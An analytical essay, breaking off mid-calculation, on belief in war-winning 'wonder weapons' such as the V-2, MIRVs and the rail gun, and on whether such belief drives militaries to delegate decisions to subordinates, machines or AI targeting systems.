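# Belief in war-winning weapons and the pressure to hand military decisions to AI

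## What a wonder weapon is and what it means to delegate a decision

A wonder weapon is a new weapon that people expect to decide a war largely by itself. That expectation defines it, whether the weapon works well, badly or not at all. The people who expect this may be a head of state, a general staff or a frightened public.

Four cases run from the Second World War to the present. Nazi Germany fired V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets, mostly at London and Antwerp, while it was losing the war on every front. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and some of its leaders expected the monopoly to last much longer. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the whole country from Soviet ballistic missiles. More recently, Russia, China and the United States have developed hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five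 times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight.

Some leaders now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. In 2017 Vladimir Putin predicted that the leader in AI would rule the world, a remark that Josef Joffe, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, quotes to dispute it. Unlike older weapons such as the V-2, which flew toward the city its crew had aimed it at, AI software can propose or pick a target, and so take over part of what commanders do. Delegation means passing a decision from the person who held it to a subordinate or a machine. Armed forces delegated long before they had computers, but it is much less clear whether belief in a war-winning weapon makes them delegate more.

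### The word *Wunderwaffe*

"Wonder weapon" translates the German *Wunderwaffe*, a word usually traced to Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry. *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (Neufeld, 2020) follows that account, saying that from 1943 Goebbels promised *Wunderwaffen* that would turn the tide and avenge the bombing of German cities. Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943) is a British report on the German rockets, whose modern editors describe an Allied fear of a "super-weapon" that German propaganda made worse.

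*Might and Right* (2024), an essay on the history blog Shells and Pebbles, disputes this origin. It found no "wonder weapon" in centrally issued Nazi propaganda, whose writers preferred "new," "miracle," "secret" or "revenge." Goebbels's own article on the V-1 fits this finding, since its title is *The Question of Revenge* (Goebbels, 1944), and the V in V-1 stands for *Vergeltung*, or vengeance. But the term was already in use during the war. Anne Frank wrote of the "Wuwa," short for wonder weapon, in her diary on June 27, 1944. (The essay takes her to mean the V-2, but Germany did not fire that rocket at London until September, while the V-1 was first used two weeks before she wrote.) The term became common in books and newspapers only after the war, and earlier in English than in German. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, helped to spread it. He had a motive, because at his trial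 in Nuremberg he presented himself as a mere technician and the wonder weapons as ludicrous.

The dispute affects what counts as evidence of belief. Shells and Pebbles goes too far in inferring from the missing word that Nazi leaders did not regard technology as decisive. German *Wunder* means both "wonder" and "miracle," so what is missing is one compound noun more than the idea behind it. According to the essay's own notes, Goebbels hinted in February 1945 at a weapon that would turn the war, without using the term.

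The essay is more convincing about the jet engine, which historians often list among the wonder weapons. The author argues that German officials adopted it as an inferior but cheaper substitute for the piston engine. If so, a weapon can come to be called a wonder weapon later even though the people who ordered it wanted something cheap. What leaders spent on a weapon, and what they gave up to get it, is better evidence of their belief in it than the slogans of the time or later memoirs.

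### New, effective and frightening weapons

Most new weapons are not wonder weapons, even when their makers describe them in grand terms. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) describes the US Navy's electromagnetic rail gun, which uses electricity instead of explosive propellant to fire a projectile at hypersonic speed. Officials called it "revolutionary," but they promised only longer range and cheaper fire, not a weapon that would win a war. The barrels wore out quickly, ships could not supply enough power, and the Navy canceled the program in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

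A technology can also be highly effective without any reputation as a war-winner. Lin's example is GPS, the satellite navigation system. In 1977 government auditors complained that the military had not formally established a need for it, and in the Gulf War of 1991 a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was hard to use. Nearly every mobile American military platform now relies on GPS. The fear a weapon causes is a poor measure of its results. The V-1 drove many families out of London in the summer of 1944, yet Neufeld finds that the attacks had no strategic result.

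Believers expect a wonder weapon to give a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that a rival can neither resist nor retaliate effectively. A state that could destroy an enemy's army but could not stop the enemy's missiles from reaching its own cities would not have a decisive advantage, because the enemy could still retaliate. A first-mover advantage is a smaller benefit that goes to whoever builds or uses a capability first, and it may not last.

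At the battle of Omdurman in 1898, a British-led force with the Maxim, the first self-loading machine gun, killed some ten thousand Sudanese and lost forty-eight of its own. Other armies then acquired automatic guns, which killed soldiers on all sides, and the advantage disappeared. Joffe concludes that wonder weapons win battles but do not change the nature of war. That fairly describes how the machine gun spread, but Omdurman is also evidence against him, because it shows that a temporary lead can be enough if the war ends before anyone counters it. The defeat broke the Sudanese state, and the losers were not helped by other armies soon having the same gun.

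Lin describes a "fallacy of the last move", the mistaken belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because rivals will not answer it. His main example is the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), a technology of the early 1970s that let one missile carry several warheads to widely separated targets. American policymakers assumed that the Soviet Union would need a generation to match American skill at making small warheads. The Soviets soon built MIRVs of their own and put them on larger missiles, which could carry more warheads each. Each country could then use only a fraction of its land-based missiles to destroy the other's, so each had a reason to fire first in a crisis. The United States had lost its lead and was less safe than before.

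### Forms of delegation

The forms of delegation differ in how much the original decision-maker settles beforehand and in who, or what, judges the situation when it comes.

In predelegation, a superior gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. A government might let a ship's captain fire without asking headquarters if an aircraft attacks the ship. The captain still has to judge whether an attack is under way, and can hesitate.

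Once a fixed automatic response is set up, no person can hesitate before it happens. A land mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and the soldier who laid it made the only human decision, perhaps years earlier. The trigger is a simple physical event that the soldier could have described exactly in advance.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action (reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). One example is a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar transmitters and dives on the one it finds. Its operator chooses the area and the kind of target, and the software selects which object to hit. The definition includes weapons that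 an operator supervises and can override, which makes sense for the study of delegation because such a weapon fires unless somebody steps in.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) draws the lines slightly differently. It separates supervised weapons, with a human "on the loop," from fully autonomous ones, with the human "out of the loop." Semi-autonomous weapons, with a human "in the loop," engage only targets that a person has selected, as some guided missiles do. The Pentagon excludes mines from the directive. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service, this means judgment about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander can therefore comply while leaving each individual shot to a machine.

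There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on these weapons. The states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

The last form, which may not count as delegation, is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. Joffe notes that Israel's armed forces used AI to generate target lists in the war against Hamas. The person who approves a target formally keeps the decision, but how much they actually decide depends on whether they have the time, information and inclination to reject what the software proposes. Someone who approves every item without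 reading it has delegated the choice, even if the regulations say that person decides.

For this reason, some analysts want to change what counts as a weapon system. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argues in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more modest update. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the secretary of defense to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Any measure of how many decisions armed forces have delegated to machines will depend on these definitions.

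### Decision time

Much of the case for delegation rests on a shortage of minutes. Decision time is what remains for a human choice after the other steps have used their share:

decision time = time to impact − (detection + communication + execution)

Time to impact runs from the launch of the attack to its arrival. Detection is the time it takes to notice the attack and confirm that it is real. Communication is the time the warning takes to reach the person with authority, and execution is the time from that person's order until the response is under way.

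In an invented example, a missile needs 30 minutes to reach its target. Detection, communication and execution take 5 minutes each, which leaves 15 minutes to decide. If a faster missile or a closer launch site halves the flight time to 15 minutes, the other steps still take 15, which leaves no time to decide.

A government in that position can try to save minutes with better sensors, a shorter chain of command or weapons that launch sooner. It can also delegate the decision to fire. If the crews at the launch site already have authority to fire, the warning no longer has to travel to the capital, which removes most of the communication time. If a machine responds by itself, the response doesn't have to wait for a human to decide.

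The formula assumes that the response must begin before the attack lands. This is true of launch on warning, the practice of firing when sensors report an incoming attack. But if a country's weapons would survive the first strike, for instance on submarines at sea, its leaders can wait for the explosions, find out who caused them and decide hours later. So a short flight time forces leaders to delegate only if they also expect to lose their means of responding.

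### From belief to delegation

The argument linking wonder weapons to delegation starts with officials who come to believe that a new weapon will decide a war. This belief leads them to underestimate its cost, overestimate its effect, and misjudge how long it will take to develop and how soon rivals will match or counter it. Authority over the weapon, or over the response to a rival's version of it, then moves to subordinates or machines.

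That move could come from fear or from misplaced confidence. If a rival's weapon could settle the war in minutes, a leader who insists on deciding in person may look like the weak point of the defense. An official who overrates what a system can do may also see little reason to keep a person checking it. Forces that can survive an attack would ease the fear, while honest testing would do more to correct the misplaced confidence.

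Belief in a wonder weapon may distort judgment and may also lead people to delegate decisions, but either could happen without the other. There is a good deal of evidence for distorted judgment, and Lin collects much of it from American programs. However, he chose technologies that people had claimed would be revolutionary, so his cases show that overestimation happens but are a weaker guide to how often. He also finds that program managers exaggerate to win funds, so an estimate can be badly wrong even if nobody sincerely believed it.

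The claim about delegation needs another kind of evidence: who held the authority to use a weapon, when that authority moved, and what reasons the people involved gave at the time. Even a clear transfer of authority proves little if something other than belief in a war-winning weapon explains it. For example, the Congressional Research Service mentions that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has jammed the radio link to a human operator. A military could want them for that reason without believing they would win a war. Leaders who believe in a war-winning weapon also don't always loosen their control over it. According to Neufeld, Hitler himself ordered the German missile campaign to shift its aim to the port of Antwerp.

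## How a weapon comes to be seen as decisive

In 1966 Stanley Resor, the US secretary of the army, told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a planned defense against ballistic missiles, and had only minor fixes left to make. Its successor, Safeguard, had only one operational site, which opened in 1975 and closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack.

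Many people contribute to such an assurance before a secretary gives it to Congress. Engineers run the first tests, a program manager reports the results, and a military service defends them in its budget. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, which recounts the Nike-X testimony, argues that estimates tend to be too hopeful because of how people reason, American military culture, and the competition for money inside the Pentagon.

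### Early results and settled minds

The planning fallacy is the habit of estimating a project's cost and duration from its best case while ignoring how similar projects turned out. Lin's example is a plan to defend the population of the continental United States against missiles within three years for $175 billion. Yet past programs overran their budgets by billions, and some delivered nothing.

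Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to dismiss the rest. Advocates of a targeting system may cite its test scores as proof that it works and treat its failures as flukes. Teams make a similar error when they explain their own results, crediting their skill when a prototype laser hits its target and blaming the weather when it misses.

People with a strong need for closure want a firm answer quickly, so they settle on one from the first information they get and then resist reconsidering it. In weapons buying, this pushes estimates of a weapon's value upward, because nobody starts a program without some encouraging result. The first evidence officials see is therefore nearly always favorable, and by the time bad news arrives they have already formed an opinion that they are reluctant to change.

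Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. People who reason this way accept thin support for claims they like but demand overwhelming proof of claims they dislike. They still use evidence and can build a coherent case, so their colleagues may not notice the double standard.

Psychologists have documented all these biases, but most of Lin's military examples are hypothetical. He does not show that a particular bias changed a particular estimate. That would be hard to show because each bias has the same result, a forecast that proves too optimistic.

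### War memories and the can-do ethos

Americans came out of the Second World War with a strong memory of technology winning it. Radar had helped defend Britain and protect Atlantic shipping, and many people believed that the atomic bombs had directly caused Japan's surrender. Historians still debate how much each contributed, especially the bombs. Lin considers the belief more important than the actual contribution, because it led later officials to expect an invention to decide the next war too.

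He also points to the military's "can-do" ethos of putting the mission first and never accepting defeat. This is useful in combat, but in a development program it can make a warning sound like defeatism. The obstacle to what a program promises is usually engineering practice or cost rather than the laws of physics, and a determined officer can persuade himself that effort will overcome either.

The Future Combat System is his best evidence. In the early 2000s the US Army tried to link lighter manned vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and precision munitions into brigades that it could deploy quickly. It canceled the program after spending at least $19 billion. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, later found a belief among those involved that managers "needed to maintain a positive attitude" to keep people motivated, and should not dwell on problems. Because this finding comes from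 an outside review, the case does not rest on guesses about what officials were thinking. Leaders of the Strategic Defense Initiative expressed a similar attitude.

American culture can strengthen this kind of optimism but cannot be its only source, because Nazi Germany also built wonder weapons, even though Germans had no memory of having won a war through technology.

### The competition for money

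A program manager's first concern is to keep the program alive, since a canceled weapon can never be shown to work. Admitting all of its problems would help rival programs that want the same money. Managers therefore have a reason to engage in strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate and systematic distortion of forecasts to win approval or funding. Rivalry between the services adds to the pressure. Lin cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who observed in 1961 that the services fight each other harder when the military budget shrinks.

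Competition can inflate estimates even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams forecast what their designs will achieve, and their forecasts are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. A military service that funds the most impressive forecast will usually pick a team that overestimated.

Many of the people who praised the Navy's rail gun in public had a stake in it. Its program manager stressed that it would deliver hypersonic projectiles over extremely long ranges within minutes, and an executive at the arms company BAE Systems said it could "revolutionize naval warfare." Early tests were promising, but engineers never solved the problems of barrel wear, slow firing and insufficient power. By the time the Navy canceled the $500 million program, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, which officials have also called revolutionary, looked like better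 investments.

The Airborne Laser was a modified Boeing 747 with a powerful chemical laser, meant to destroy ballistic missiles in their boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the engines burn. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said it might belong with the atomic bomb and the microchip among the few inventions that revolutionize warfare. The Pentagon mothballed it in December 2011. Robert Gates, who had been secretary of defense until that summer, explained that a working fleet would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a launch. Even perfect results in trials would not have shown that the laser would be useful in a war.

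Outsiders usually can't tell whether an official who makes such claims believes them. Lin says the effect on the institution may be the same either way. That is true of spending but less true of delegation, because an official who exaggerates a weapon's promise to win funds, while privately doubting it, has little reason to trust it with a decision. Strategic misrepresentation can therefore explain much waste, but not why anyone would give up control.

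### MIRV and the fallacy of the last move

Officials can overrate a weapon without thinking it will win a war, as the Navy did with the rail gun. They will see it as decisive only if they also discount how their rivals will respond. In 1969 the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, called this error "the fallacy of the last move". A year later the United States began to deploy MIRVs, warheads carried on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets.

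President Lyndon Johnson had approved the program in 1965, partly so that American missiles could swamp any Soviet missile defense. It was also a cheap way to add warheads. The United States had stopped building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at 1,054, and the Vietnam War had left little appetite for a larger arms race, but MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads on its existing missiles. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) shows that President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to use MIRVs to regain nuclear superiority. This fits an argument by the political scientist Kendrick Kuo, whom Lin cites, that military innovation is riskiest when a state's commitments outgrow its resources, a situation in which leaders badly want a cheap solution to work.

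In 1971 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, called MIRV the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I accords, which capped missile launchers but not warheads. The next month Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones.

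Some people in Washington did not share the assumption Lin describes, that the lead would last a generation. Kieninger finds that in January 1968 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned that accurate MIRVs on the largest Soviet missile, the SS-9, could destroy American missiles in their silos. By June 1969 the CIA had seen the first signs of a Soviet program. That month the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviets could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. According to a memo to Kissinger, 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads.

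The agency's director, Gerard Smith, wanted both countries to stop testing MIRVs before either had finished developing them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected. Wheeler argued in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) that limiting technology through a test ban was neither desirable nor feasible, and that a ban could leave the United States without a hedge against Soviet cheating. Nixon forbade Smith to propose the halt. In April 1970 the White House offered a ban, but required on-site inspections that it knew Moscow would refuse. The Soviets instead proposed banning production and deployment while allowing testing, which would have let them catch up.

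Soviet designers started work on their first MIRVed missile in 1969, two years before Laird's "last frontier" remark, according to archival documents described in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). Soviet MIRV tests began in 1973 and deployment in 1974. By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 of these missiles with more than 3,000 warheads, while the American ICBM force had reached about 2,200 warheads by the middle of the decade. Even the arms control agency had forecast the eight-warhead missile four years later than it arrived.

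MIRVs rewarded whoever fired first, for a simple arithmetical reason. An attacker needs about two warheads to be reasonably confident of destroying a missile in a hardened silo. If each attacking missile carries *n* warheads, then:

missiles spent per silo attacked = 2 / *n*

If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, and each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys and runs out first. A missile with ten warheads can attack five silos. If two rivals each have 1,000 of these missiles, the one that fires first can attack all of the other's silos with 200 missiles and have 800 left.

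Americans debating nuclear strategy in the late 1970s often assumed that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90 percent of the American ones. The Soviet missiles were vulnerable too, and in 1978 US intelligence estimated that only about 650 of them would survive an American first strike.

But the danger was smaller than many Americans believed. Missile submarines at sea would have survived and could have destroyed most of the Soviet economy. *SALT II*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, records that around the start of the second round of talks in 1972, the Joint Chiefs thought a successful strike on the silos "extremely difficult, if not impossible," and the Air Force considered the threat grossly exaggerated.

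US intelligence also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Analysts thought that half the warheads on the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets. Soviet planners, working from their own flight tests, put the distance at 350 to 400 meters. Analysts commonly measure a warhead's power against a silo as its yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of this distance. Using the midpoint of each range, this means the American error made a warhead of a given yield look more than twice as effective as it was. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that US intelligence credited it with a decade earlier. By then, fear of the Soviet force had helped justify two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II.

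Washington first overestimated how long its lead would last, and then overestimated what the Soviets could do once they had caught up. The program also continued after one of its main justifications had weakened. In 1972 a treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites, which left few defenses for extra warheads to overwhelm, yet the arms race "didn't skip a beat," as Michael Krepon puts it in Arms Control Wonk (2016).

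Some scholars deny that MIRV was a blunder. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, a Stimson Center volume, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that American leaders wanted weapons that could destroy silos because they thought the nuclear balance affected how allies and the Soviet Union behaved. On this view, restraint would also have had drawbacks. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin reply in the same volume that limits on MIRVs around 1970 would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous. Nobody can test either claim, but Green and Long show that a government may knowingly choose a temporary lead.

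That seems to describe Kissinger better than the fallacy does. In 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more thoughtfully. But Krepon points out in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that Kissinger had told Nixon in a July 1970 memo that American silos would become vulnerable once the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. He went ahead anyway because the Soviets were deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year and he wanted a counterweight. Laird's remark remains a good example of the fallacy, but MIRV as a whole is a less clear one than Lin suggests.

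### GPS and Amara's law

Skeptics have also been wrong. Some doubted that GPS would work, and the US military now worries that it depends on the system too much. Nobody would have built it if everyone had refused to pay for unproven ideas. Some optimism about American technology was also justified. In 1991, precision weapons, stealth aircraft and networked command helped a coalition drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait with a ground campaign of only 100 hours.

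The futurist Roy Amara said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin explains this rule, known as Amara's law, by arguing that early forecasts concentrate on direct uses, some of which fail because supporting technology is missing. Later, engineers fix the faults and users find applications nobody had planned. An early forecaster might have imagined using electricity to electrocute enemy soldiers, but its main military value came through radio, radar, computers and guided weapons.

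The law is a useful general reminder to discount early promises and not to write off a technology because its first version is clumsy. But a buyer cannot use it to decide which technology to fund. It gives no date at which the short run ends, so the manager of any failing program can claim that success is still to come. In its fifth year, the rail gun could have looked like a technology that would eventually succeed, as GPS did. The law also draws on a biased sample, because people seldom discuss the long-run effects of inventions that armies abandoned.

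GPS, Lin's example, fits only half of Amara's law. People underestimated its long-run effect, as the law predicts, but many also underestimated it at the start. Regens, Uttley, and Vandepeer describe a similar case in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*. They conclude that aircraft, tanks, submarines and other new technologies together transformed warfare by the end of the First World War in 1918, though few commanders at the time saw them as more than novelties. They also find that since 1914 new weapons have more often disrupted an existing way of fighting than replaced it. That record is a better guide than Amara's law to the odds that a weapon will be decisive, although it depends on their judgment of what counts as a transformation.

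### When overconfidence helps

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that overconfidence can be an advantage. In war and international politics, where the stakes are high and information is poor, confident leaders seize opportunities that cautious ones miss and persevere after setbacks. He adds that too much overconfidence leads to miscalculation and unnecessary conflict. Lin extends the argument to weapons development, where a team that gave up after the first failed test would never finish a weapon. He compares this to business research finding that overconfident chief executives make better use of opportunities to innovate but also overestimate the returns on their investments.

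The extension is plausible, but an enemy can expose a wartime leader's mistake within weeks, while a program manager may spend public money on a weapon for fifteen years without facing an enemy. The manager may also have moved to another post before the weapon fails.

Johnson's argument also concerns the will to act, and it gives no reason to want inflated estimates. Engineers can be determined to make a laser work while somebody else judges whether it will. Lin proposes a similar arrangement, with independent technical reviews from early in a program and funding in stages that depend on demonstrated results. Before anyone built the Airborne Laser, a reviewer with no stake in it could have asked how a 747 was supposed to survive over enemy territory.

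## The German V-weapons and the misjudgment of cost and effect

Germany's air force developed the V-1 flying bomb, and its army developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Each carried less than a ton of explosive, and neither could reliably hit anything smaller than a city. But the V-2 cost at least ten times as much to make as the V-1, according to Michael Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum.

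### How the V-1 and V-2 worked

The V-1 looked like a small airplane without a cockpit, about 25 feet long, with an engine shaped like a stovepipe above its tail. The engine burned low-grade fuel in rapid pulses, and the noise gave the V-1 its nickname, "buzz bomb." The engine needed forward speed to start, so a steam catapult launched the V-1 from a 150-foot ramp. According to Kloeppel (1997), in *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II*, the Germans built each ramp to point at the target, and a gyroscope kept the V-1 on that heading. A small propeller on the nose turned during flight, and after a number of turns that the crew had set before launch, the controls tipped the aircraft into a dive. A flight of 150 miles took about half an hour.

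The V-2 was a 46-foot rocket that weighed more than 13 tons at launch. A turbine pumped alcohol and liquid oxygen into its engine, which burned for about a minute while gyroscopes and fins steered it. The engine cut out when the rocket was moving fast enough to reach its target, and then it flew like an artillery shell. It rose at least 50 miles and came down faster than sound about five minutes after launch. People on the ground had no warning, and no defense of the time could stop it. Crews brought the rocket to its launch site on a trailer, so Allied bombers had little to look for.

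### The army's sponsorship and Hitler's change of mind

The rocket began as an artillery project. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany's conventional weapons but did not mention rockets, and in 1929 an army ordnance officer, Karl Becker, started a study of their military uses. Becker had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired just over 300 shells into Paris from more than 70 miles away in 1918 but failed to break French morale. An unsigned essay on the website Weapons and Warfare, which appears to reproduce the conclusion of Neufeld's book *The Rocket and the Reich*, suggests that Becker thought the gun failed because it was not revolutionary enough. He still believed that the sudden appearance of a radically new weapon could stun an enemy.

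Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the rocket program under Becker, used the Paris Gun as his benchmark and wanted twice its range and a warhead a hundred times heavier than its shell. Kloeppel adds that half the rockets were supposed to miss the target by no more than 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the distance flown, or about half a mile at a range of 200 miles. The V-2 never came close. The requirements were technically demanding, but none of them tested the assumption that shelling a city would make its people give up, even though the Paris Gun had already given the army reason to doubt it.

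Hitler's interest in the V-weapons depended on how the war was going. Funding shrank after the quick victories of 1939 and 1940, when Germany seemed likely to win before the rocket was ready (Gruen 1998, *Preemptive Defense*, an official US Air Force history). After the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled outside Moscow in late 1941 and the United States entered the war, Dornberger offered Hitler a plan to fire as many as 5,000 rockets a year at Britain, beginning with London in 1943. In April 1942 Hitler gave the V-weapons top priority.

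*Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) recounts the first successful V-2 test flight, on October 3, 1942, when the rocket landed about 125 miles away in the Baltic Sea. That month Hitler told Speer, his armaments minister, that he wanted 5,000 rockets in stock before the first attack. By the end of the year he had approved mass production. Hitler thought that only terror could answer the Allied bombing of German cities, and he accepted the advice of Dornberger and others that the British public would crack. The army also told him that Germany was in an international missile race it must not lose. Britain, at least, was not in such a race. Its experts knew so little about liquid-fuel rockets that when they studied photographs of the V-2 in 1943, they assumed it burned solid fuel.

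Gruen also says that in March 1943 Hitler withdrew the rocket's priority for two months because he had dreamed that it would never reach England. The story deserves caution because Gruen recommends Dornberger's memoir, and Neufeld's article *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority* describes the memoir's version of this struggle as "very influential but inaccurate."

On July 8, 1943, Hitler ordered the V-2 into series production, at a planned rate of 2,000 a month. George Rickhey, who went on to direct the main V-2 factory, later claimed to have thought this premature because the rocket could not be aimed at particular targets and the damage from random hits would not justify its cost. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), part of an official American study of what the bombing of Germany had achieved, reports that his superiors overruled him. Rickhey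 may have reached this view only afterward, since the Survey complained that every senior German it questioned was trying to shift blame.

The tests support him, though. Early in 1944, engineers found that about 80 percent of the rockets they fired were bursting in the air before reaching the target. The engineers took three months to fix this, and in June Hitler cut production to 156 rockets a month until they had done so. Dornberger had proposed to bombard London in 1943, but the first rocket did not fall there until September 8, 1944.

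The desire for revenge also affected how Germany used the weapons. By April 1944 it had some V-1s ready, while Allied troops and supplies were gathering in southern England for the invasion of France. Hitler held the V-1s back for a massed strike on London, which got off to a disorganized start a week after the Allies landed. After a year of promising vengeance, Goebbels then oversold the results. Germans who saw the war continue as before became disillusioned, and Neufeld notes that Goebbels waited two months before telling them about the V-2.

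### Numbers, accuracy and deaths

| | V-1 | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Built | about 30,000 | about 6,000 |
| Launched in attacks | about 22,400 | about 3,200 |
| Explosive in each | 1,870 pounds | 1,650 pounds |
| Labor to build one | 800 hours | 7,500 hours (the thousandth) |

The production totals come from the records of Speer's ministry, the labor figures from the Survey, the launch totals from Weapons and Warfare, and the explosive weights from Gruen. Much of the output never reached the enemy. Rickhey estimated that engineers used about 3,000 V-2s trying to make the rocket work, roughly as many as the army fired in the war. The Survey estimated that Germany lost 5,000 to 6,000 V-1s during launch and several thousand more on the way to the launch sites.

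On the night of June 15, 1944, German crews fired about 300 V-1s at London, and 73 fell on the city. The rest ran out of fuel, strayed off course or were shot down by British guns and fighters. The Survey counted roughly 1,000 V-2s that came down in the London area and killed about 2,700 people. That is an average of fewer than three deaths per rocket, though the worst single hits killed hundreds.

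Neufeld told Smithsonian magazine that Germany fired more V-2s at Belgium than at England. He estimates that the V-2 killed a little over 5,000 people, mainly in London and Antwerp. Subtracting the Survey's London figure leaves about 2,300 deaths elsewhere, most presumably in and around Antwerp. The V-1 and V-2 together killed more than 15,000 people and wounded 47,000 in England, Belgium, France, Poland and Germany, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons*.

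The leadership had expected the rocket to do what a bomber fleet could not. A simple calculation compares the two, using American tons of 2,000 pounds:

3,200 rockets × 1,650 pounds = 5.28 million pounds, or about 2,640 tons of explosive

On September 17, 1944, nine days after the first V-2 hit London, the Royal Air Force (RAF) dropped more than 3,800 tons of bombs, including their casings, on airfields in the Netherlands in a single raid of about 700 sorties. All the V-2 warheads fired in the war weighed less, about 3,520 tons at 2,200 pounds each, including their casings. The V-1s carried about 21,000 tons of explosive in total, less than the weight of bombs that the RAF's heavy bombers dropped on V-weapon targets in July 1944 alone.

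This was foreseeable at the time. If Dornberger's 5,000 rockets a year had all worked and hit London, their warheads would have weighed 5,500 tons in total, less than the bombs dropped in two such raids.

Bomber raids also lost trained crews, which rockets did not carry, and by 1944 the Allies controlled the air over Britain. Germany therefore had a reason to want a weapon that could reach London without a pilot. But the V-1 could do that too, with a slightly larger charge than the V-2 and at a fraction of the price.

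Neufeld argues that the missiles came too early, before anyone had the guidance or the nuclear warheads that would make them effective. The more common belief is that they came too late. The Survey speculated that the outcome for London might have been considerably different if the V-2 campaign had started a year earlier with ten times as many rockets. Germany could not have done this. Its best monthly output was about 900, and Rickhey said that the fuel shortage alone made Hitler's plan to open with 5,000 rockets impractical.

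### The prisoners at Mittelbau-Dora

In August 1943 the RAF bombed Peenemünde, the research center on the Baltic coast where engineers had developed the rocket. Hitler ordered production moved underground, into old mine tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. According to the National WWII Museum, the rocket program was already short of workers, and its leaders had decided with Speer's ministry to use concentration camp prisoners. Within days the SS, which ran the camps, sent a first group from Buchenwald.

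These prisoners became the core of the Dora camp. They blasted out the tunnels day and night and slept in them, in bunks thick with dust. Neufeld (2020) writes in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* that 3,000 died by the end of the first winter, and that the SS sent another 3,000, ill or dying, to other camps, where they died. Guards beat or shot men who could not keep up and hanged others they accused of sabotage.

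About 60,000 people passed through Dora and its subcamps, known together as Mittelbau, and 20,000 to 25,000 of them died. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of the deaths to the V-2 and most of the others to a program to build fighter aircraft underground. About twice as many people died making the V-2 as died in V-2 attacks. Neufeld's 10,000 excludes prisoners who worked on the rocket elsewhere, up to 10,000 of whom he thinks may also have died.

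Petersen explains how engineers at Peenemünde came to accept this. Only a fraction of them were committed Nazis. Living and working together in a secret community, they became convinced that the nation's survival depended on their work, and they came to care much less about other people's suffering. Belief in the weapon was one cause among several, along with ambition, fear and pressure from the military.

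The treatment of prisoners also harmed production. So many died that the factory had to keep training replacements, and the Survey found that this made it hard to maintain standards. The delicate controls in the rocket's fins had a high rejection rate, and a saboteur could ruin them by letting in dust.

### Could Germany have built 24,000 fighters instead?

Weapons and Warfare cites the Bombing Survey for the best-known estimate of the effort Germany put into producing V-weapons. The estimate is that production in 1944 and 1945 took as much effort as building 24,000 fighters, at a time when Germany was making 36,000 aircraft a year. This figure covers both the V-1 and the V-2, so it should not be attributed to the V-2 alone.

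The V-weapons chapter of the Survey's aircraft report does not contain this figure, but its labor estimates allow a rough check:

30,000 V-1s × 800 hours = 24 million hours

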